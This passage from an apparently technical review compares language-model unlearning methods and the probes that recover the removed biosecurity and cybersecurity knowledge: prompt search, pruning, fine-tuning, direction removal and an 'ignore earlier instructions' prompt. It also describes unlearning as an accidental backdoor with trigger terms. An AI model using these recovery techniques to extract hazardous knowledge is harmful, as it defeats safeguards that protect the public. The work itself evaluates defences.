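| Pruning 0.9% of the weights | 500 million bits | Papers behind the exam, through unsigned scores |
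| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set texts | Far more than the exam needs | General biology texts |

Only the third probe, a search tuned to each question, has both access to the answer key and enough capacity to encode all of it, so it can force the model to give correct answers.

For written answers, the adversarial compression ratio accounts for how much of the answer the prompt could have supplied. It divides the length of the answer by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model write it. A ratio of 2 means that, for example, a ten-token prompt produced a twenty-token answer, so the model probably supplied some of the content. On the first 100 biology questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the base version of Zephyr, 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU. A model that knew no virology would still complete familiar phrases from a short prompt, so even a ratio above 1 should be compared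 with the ratio for a model that lacks the knowledge.

In a related test in the same paper, Feng and colleagues counted how often a short optimised prompt could make a model write the right answer. The prompts worked more often on NPO models than on the base model. Unlearning is very unlikely to have taught the NPO models virology, so the test was evidently measuring, at least in part, how easily a prompt could steer a model's writing.

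Some evaluators deliberately put relevant information in the prompt. Diamant and colleagues add questions and answers that come progressively closer to the forget set, and in the extreme case belong to it, to simulate someone who already knows part of a dangerous subject and wants to learn more. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) likewise gives the model true facts about an author before asking about the same author. Under one such attack, a model unlearned with SimNPO scored 0.544 for overlap with the correct answers, slightly above the original model's 0.529. The paper describes the unlearning as fully undone. With only 40 questions, the difference could be chance, and a model can also raise its overlap by reusing words from the prompt. These tests are a reasonable way to check whether a partly informed user could get help, but they are weak evidence of what knowledge remained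 in the weights.

### The same probe on a model that never learned the subject

The most direct control is to run the probe on a model that never had the knowledge. Until O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models, this was practical mainly for invented facts, because training a model from scratch is expensive. They trained their models under a computing contract worth $476,000.

O'Brien and colleagues ran several probes on the filtered models, but not enhanced GCG or set difference pruning. One probe added a disturbance to the activations, optimised on 32 held-out questions to work across the whole exam. It was surprisingly effective against the filtered models when answers were scored by letter, but not when they were scored by text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

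This is the best evidence that a universal probe can raise a letter score without recovering knowledge. It also suggests that limiting Łucki and colleagues' search to six questions doesn't fully guard against misleading gains, since 32 questions produced one while revealing only 64 bits of the answer key. However, an optimised prefix may be less able to do this, because a disturbance to the activations can take values that no text would produce. In a separate test, the filtered models were robust to a universal prompt found by a form of GCG, particularly under text scoring.

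Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text gave a much clearer result. It left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking (also called RR). The filtered models evidently didn't learn the exam material from Wikipedia, so the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must already have been in their weights.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on the forget set itself, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models showed substantial resistance throughout. It is therefore very unlikely that the RMU version of Zephyr, which scored 62.4% after fine-tuning on five such texts, learned the subject from them. Of all the recoveries, this control most strongly supports those from brief fine-tuning as evidence that the model still held the knowledge.

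A control is informative only if the probe can recover knowledge when it is there. When Chen and colleagues ran their relearning attacks on TOFU with plain stochastic gradient descent, a simple training algorithm, the scores of both the unlearned models and the controls stayed the same. An evaluator who saw only that result might conclude that the unlearned models held no more of the knowledge than the controls. But the unlearned models recovered much more with the AdamW algorithm, so the first attack had been too weak to recover anything.

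Filtered models are also not exactly equivalent to models that never saw the material. The strong filter's list of terms caught about 98% of the hazardous papers in a test set, so it would miss some. *DETER* (2026) points out that even careful filtering relies on an estimate of which documents teach a subject, and that a model may still learn some of it from the documents left in. If the filtered models know a little virology, their 40% is slightly too high a baseline for ignorance, and subtracting it would understate how much a probe recovers.

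The filtered models also differ from Zephyr in their training and general ability, so their scores can't be subtracted directly from Zephyr's. The unfiltered model from the same project is a much closer match. An evaluator could apply RMU or NPO to it, run enhanced GCG and set difference pruning on the unlearned model, and repeat both probes on the filtered models. If the unlearned model gained far more than the filtered ones by both letter and text scoring, the extra gain would be good evidence that the knowledge had survived unlearning.

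## Which unlearning methods withstand the probes?

Some unlearning methods hold up much better than others, but every method below that researchers tested with prompt search, pruning and fine-tuning revealed the suppressed knowledge under at least one of them. Several newer methods resist fine-tuning well, but their inventors tested them with little else. They may still fail other probes, as RMU did after resisting one. A low score after a probe may mean only that unlearning broke the model.

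### Nine methods, four probes

Dang and colleagues make the broadest comparison in an appendix, using nine methods to remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Three work on activations: RMU; adaptive RMU, which scales the random vector to the length of the text's own activations; and RSV, which adds a random vector to the activations instead of replacing them. The other six pair NPO, DPO and SimNPO with each of two retain losses, KL and MSE, which measure drift from the base model in different ways. The table gives accuracy for eight of the nine after enhanced GCG and set difference pruning.

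| Method | Bio, no probe | Bio, prefix | Bio, pruning | Cyber, no probe | Cyber, prefix | Cyber, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | | | 44.3% | | |
| RMU | 28.0% | 30.9% | 57.7% | 28.6% | 30.4% | 40.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 29.4% | 43.9% | 57.0% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 41.3% |
| RSV | 27.8% | 37.0% | 57.8% | 28.9% | 31.7% | 39.4% |
| NPO+KL | 28.8% | 32.2% | 56.4% | 25.6% | 29.8% | 40.6% |
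| NPO+MSE | 27.0% | 52.9% | 55.9% | 25.4% | 25.3% | 36.3% |
| DPO+KL | 29.1% | 43.4% | 53.9% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 35.3% |
| DPO+MSE | 28.0% | 33.5% | 55.1% | 23.9% | 26.0% | 37.4% |
| SimNPO+KL | 26.5% | 29.7% | 55.7% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 39.9% |

Pruning recovered 70% to 82% of the lost biology accuracy from every model in the table, while the optimised prefix recovered 8% to 69%. After pruning, SimNPO+KL and NPO+MSE score within 0.2 percentage points of each other, although someone who ran only the prompt search would conclude that SimNPO+KL is safe and NPO+MSE is not. Removing directions from the activations worked at least as well as pruning on all eight models, with biology scores from 55.1% to 64.8%.

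Pruning had a small advantage because Dang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of thresholds and kept the best score. But the prefix results are also less stable than the pruning results. Training with added noise changed some of the prefix's scores by more than ten points, but pruning's biology score by no more than 2.8.

Pruning worked better on these NPO models than on the one Łucki and colleagues trained, perhaps because Dang and colleagues updated only a limited set of layers, which could make the block more compact. They also used Wikipedia text instead of MMLU to decide which weights to spare, so the large recoveries don't depend on protecting the weights that matter for a multiple-choice exam.

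The choice of weights to prune probably didn't supply the answers. Dang and colleagues scored the weights on cybersecurity texts, which don't contain the answers to biology questions, then pruned the models and gave them the biology exam. RMU's score still rose from 28.0% to 53.9%, and the nine methods ended up between 37.2% and 54.2%. Restored exam technique could explain the lowest of these scores, since a model that knows almost none of the material can reach about 40%, but six of the nine methods reached 49.8% or more.

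Fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set likewise brought back biology knowledge, and fine-tuning on the biology set brought back cybersecurity knowledge, so the two subjects probably share part of the same block. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text recovered less and left the models well below the base model. This may be because Wikipedia was also the retain set, so unlearning had already trained the models to treat that text as the base model does, and further training had little to correct.

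### Unlearning as an accidental backdoor

Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to planting a backdoor, which an attacker does by adding poisoned examples to the training data. In RMU, the forget set plays the role of those examples, and words that are common in hazardous texts become triggers that shift the model's activations towards the random vector. The retain loss acts as a defence against the backdoor.

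The test for triggers used MMLU questions with one wrong option replaced by the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a frequent term in the forget set. An obviously irrelevant option should make a question slightly easier, and the base model's score did rise, from 58.4% to 59.8%. RMU's score fell from 56.8% to 47.3%, and DPO+MSE's fell from 53.5% to 24.9%, which is chance level.

RMU adds noise to the activations by design, but NPO and DPO do not. Dang and colleagues argue that the effect is the same. Suppose a small random vector $v$, with an average of zero and variance $\mu$, disturbs the activations $z$. The average loss on the forget-set answer then becomes

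$$\mathbb{E}_{v}[\ell(z+v)]\approx \ell(z)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_z^2\,\ell(z)\big)$$

The trace is the sum of the loss's upward curvature in each direction. If it is positive, noise raises the loss, which is what NPO is designed to do.

Noise raises the loss, but a higher loss does not establish that noise is the cause, because training can also raise it in other ways, for instance by making some neurons work against the answer. There is better evidence from the layer just after the one where RMU acts. It reacted less to extra noise in both families of unlearned model than in the base model, as it would if its input were already noisy.

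The account fits the recoveries well. If a trigger blocks the knowledge, the knowledge should return when a probe disguises the trigger, as altered spellings did with RMU, or removes the model's reaction to it, as pruning does. But the account doesn't predict which probe will work best on which method, and the defence it inspired doesn't stop hazardous knowledge from being recovered. That defence, adding noise to the activations on the retain set, raised the DPO+MSE model's score on the altered MMLU questions to 56.0%. Models trained this way relearned hazardous knowledge faster, though, and the noise had no consistent effect on the other probes.

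### SSIUU: penalising the neurons that block

If unlearning hides an answer by training some neurons to oppose it, one remedy is to penalise that opposition as it develops. Yang and colleagues do this in SSIUU, short for suppressing spurious unlearning neurons. It adds a second term to the loss of gradient difference:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in I^-}\big(A_i^{(t)}-A_i^{(t-1)}\big)^2$$

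$A_i^{(t)}$ is the influence of component $i$ on the forgotten answer at training step $t$, and $I^-$ is the set of components whose influence is negative. The penalty keeps these negative influences roughly constant, so the easiest remaining way to lower the answer's probability is to weaken the components that support it. To save computing, Yang and colleagues calculate influence for individual weights, multiplying each by the gradient of the answer's probability.

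They tested the method on facts about celebrities by retraining unlearned models on either part of the forget set or 1,000 unrelated general instructions. The table shows how many of the other forgotten facts returned in Llama-3.2-3B.

| Method | After 10% of the forget set | After 30% of the forget set | After general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
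| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

SSIUU clearly improves on gradient difference, the method it builds on. Its lead over NPO is much less certain, because the forget set has only about 33 questions, so a gap of 3.5 points is about one question. The lead was larger in Qwen-2.5-3B, at 29.4% against NPO's 47.9% after retraining on 30% of the forget set.

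Yang and colleagues counted only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong, so every score began at zero. The questions have three options, so a model that knew nothing but guessed afresh after retraining would get a third of them right. SSIUU's scores are all below a third and show no sign of recovered knowledge, but they could also mean that retraining changed few of the model's answers.

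At intermediate layers, SSIUU also left the activations' preference for the right answer close to 50%, as expected if the model has no information either way, whereas gradient difference had pushed it far below chance. On TOFU, where the model writes its answers, retraining on 30% of the forget set raised the SSIUU model's overlap with the correct answers from 17.8% to 37.5%, so some knowledge probably survived SSIUU too. After the same retraining, the overlap reached 51.7% with gradient difference and 91.0% with RMU.

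SSIUU averaged 56.3% on five general tests, close to the original model's 57.4%, so damage to the model doesn't explain the resistance. However, the weight $\lambda$ must be chosen carefully, because too small a value left the model vulnerable to retraining and too large a value began to erase facts it should have kept.

### Moving the changes where relearning is slow

Xiao and colleagues start from their finding that relearning quickly reverses changes along a few dominant directions in the activations. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes those directions before it calculates the forget loss:

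$$P_\perp(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle\,v_k$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation on the forget set, and the other $v_k$ are the directions along which activations vary most. Once these are removed, changes along the remaining, minor directions reduce the loss.

MCU modifies an existing forget loss, so it can't work alone. Xiao and colleagues applied it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of each feed-forward block towards a right angle with its original output. Feed-forward blocks are thought to store many of a network's facts. They also combined MCU with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique that removes widely shared directions from the gradients before each update. In the table, Llama-3.1-8B relearns on four fifths of a set of biology questions and is tested on the rest.

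| Method | MMLU | Bio, unlearned | Bio, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.1% | 64.0% | |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

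The model in the last row still scores near chance after relearning, and it has lost less than a point of general ability. CIR accounts for most of this resistance to relearning. Adding MCU alone to MLP Breaking lowered the relearned score by 1.3 points, while adding CIR lowered it by 29.1.

Adding MCU to CIR helps, but it is hard to tell how much. When Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten equally well, MCU lowered the score after relearning from 29.6% to 25.4% in biology and from 38.9% to 32.6% in cybersecurity. The biology test has only about 29 held-out questions. SAM, a rival addition that trains the model to tolerate small changes to its weights, did worse than MCU in biology but better in cybersecurity, at 28.5% against 31.6%. The cybersecurity result for SAM is in the appendix, not the main table.

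MCU may work by exploiting a weakness of relearning, which, according to Xiao and colleagues' theory, reverses changes along minor directions only very slowly. The knowledge could therefore still be in the weights, behind a block that relearning is bad at removing.

Xiao and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, which fine-tunes the unlearned model until its activations match the original model's on four fifths of the forget set. The attack fully restored the gradient ascent model's biology score, to 64.7%, while the best MCU model reached 28.0%. This is encouraging, but against that MCU model the attack was hardly stronger than ordinary relearning, and in cybersecurity it was weaker (28.7% against 31.6% for relearning). Xiao and colleagues list jailbreaks and quantisation as future tests, and they tried neither an optimised prefix nor set difference pruning.

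### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, take a more drastic approach, which leaves the old weights behind. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_y p_T(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_S(y\mid x)}$$

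which is zero when student and teacher give every possible next token the same probability.

In their first experiment, they trained a small model on English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove, and a second model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically, which counts as perfect unlearning by the usual behavioural definition. Yet when they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's head start came from what remained in its weights. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the skills to remove.

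A developer has no perfectly ignorant model to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They unlearned each teacher with RMU, gradient difference or MaxEnt, then distilled it into a randomly initialised student. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its probability evenly on the forget set. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The worst case was RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right. The corresponding figures for MaxEnt were 80% and 1.3%. A student can learn any knowledge that remains in its teacher's outputs, so incomplete suppression is likely to carry over.

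Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. The student starts as the unlearned model when $\alpha=0$ and from random weights when $\alpha=\beta=1$. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP.

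The robustness tests for distilled students use relearning at several learning rates and count the worst result. There is good reason to expect randomly initialised students to resist prompts and pruning too, because a prefix or a deletion can't uncover knowledge that the student never received. The argument is weaker for UNDO at low values of $\alpha$, because many of the old weights remain.

*DUET* (2026) also uses distillation, but its teacher is a base model with an optimised prefix that tells it to withhold the targeted knowledge. The paper tests both teacher and distilled model with a prompt that orders them to ignore earlier instructions. On 500 questions about Harry Potter, this prompt raised the teacher's score from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the base model's 40.0 without the prefix, while the distilled model's score stayed low. This is an easy test for the distilled model, which has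 no earlier instruction to ignore. If the distilled model starts from the base model's weights, the Korean experiment suggests that fine-tuning would quickly restore the knowledge.

### Resistance or damage?

A model that can no longer process a question will fail it under any probe, so damage can easily be mistaken for resistance. The researcher who looked for refusal directions in six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct also ran two probes that show this. One removed directions tied to the forbidden subject from the activations, and the other fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. The base model scored 73.2% in biology.

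| Method | Bio, unlearned | Bio, directions removed | Bio, after maths | MMLU, before maths | MMLU, after maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | None confirmed | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
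| Gradient difference | 26.4% | None confirmed | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

ILU is added to training and is meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning, while IDK-AP trains the model to say that it doesn't know. RMU is the clearest case of hidden knowledge. It left general ability nearly intact, and both probes restored much of the model's accuracy on biology. MMLU fell slightly during the maths training, so a general recovery in ability can't explain the gain in biology. ILU helped against the maths training, which restored 61% of the accuracy lost to ILU-RMU, compared with 92% for RMU. It made no difference when directions were removed, which recovered about 60% for both methods.

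The model unlearned with gradient difference scored at chance on MMLU, so it could hardly answer anything. Removing directions recovered nothing that the researcher could confirm, but with a model this damaged, that doesn't show that the method resists the probe. After the maths training, its MMLU and biology scores rose by nearly the same amount.

IDK-AP looks the most resistant of the six, but it had also lost a good deal of general ability. If ILU-RMU's MMLU score of 65.3% is close to the original model's, IDK-AP kept only about 55% of the original's lead over chance. If general damage reduced its biology knowledge in the same proportion, removing the block completely would bring its biology score to about 52%, not 73%. Removing directions would then have recovered about two fifths of the possible gain, rather than under a fifth. The correction is rough, because damage need not affect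 every subject equally, but it shows that general damage can make a model look more secure than it is.

Even a model's MMLU score may not reveal damage. The NPO model scored 54.6% but wrote incoherent text whatever the question. In a small sample from the RMU model, the reasoning supported only 40% of the answers that removing directions had corrected, and 63% of those the model had got right all along. Much of the incoherence therefore came from unlearning rather than the probe. To credit a method with resistance, an evaluator has to find that both the MMLU score and the written answers are sound before and after the probe.

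### Combinations still to be tried

The table lists the recovery tests behind each of these results.

| Method | Recovery tests | Knowledge removed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, NPO, DPO and variants (Dang and colleagues) | Prefix, pruning, direction removal, logit lens, fine-tuning | WMDP |
| SSIUU | Fine-tuning, logit lens | Celebrities, TOFU |
| MCU with CIR | Fine-tuning, activation matching | WMDP, dates of events |
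| Distillation and UNDO | Fine-tuning | Korean, arithmetic, WMDP |
| *DUET* | A prompt to ignore instructions | Harry Potter |
| ILU-RMU, NPO-ILU, IDK-AP | Direction removal, fine-tuning | WMDP biology |

SSIUU most needs a pruning test on WMDP. Its penalty limits the growth of weights that oppose an answer, so set difference pruning should find little to delete. If pruning still restored the answers, something the penalty doesn't limit must have been suppressing them. MCU with CIR hasn't been tested with either an optimised prefix or pruning. The pruning test matters more because its result doesn't depend on how fast training reverses the unlearning.

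The results from Che and colleagues suggest that a method that resists fine-tuning will often resist prompts too, but that inference is weaker for methods designed around fine-tuning, such as MCU.
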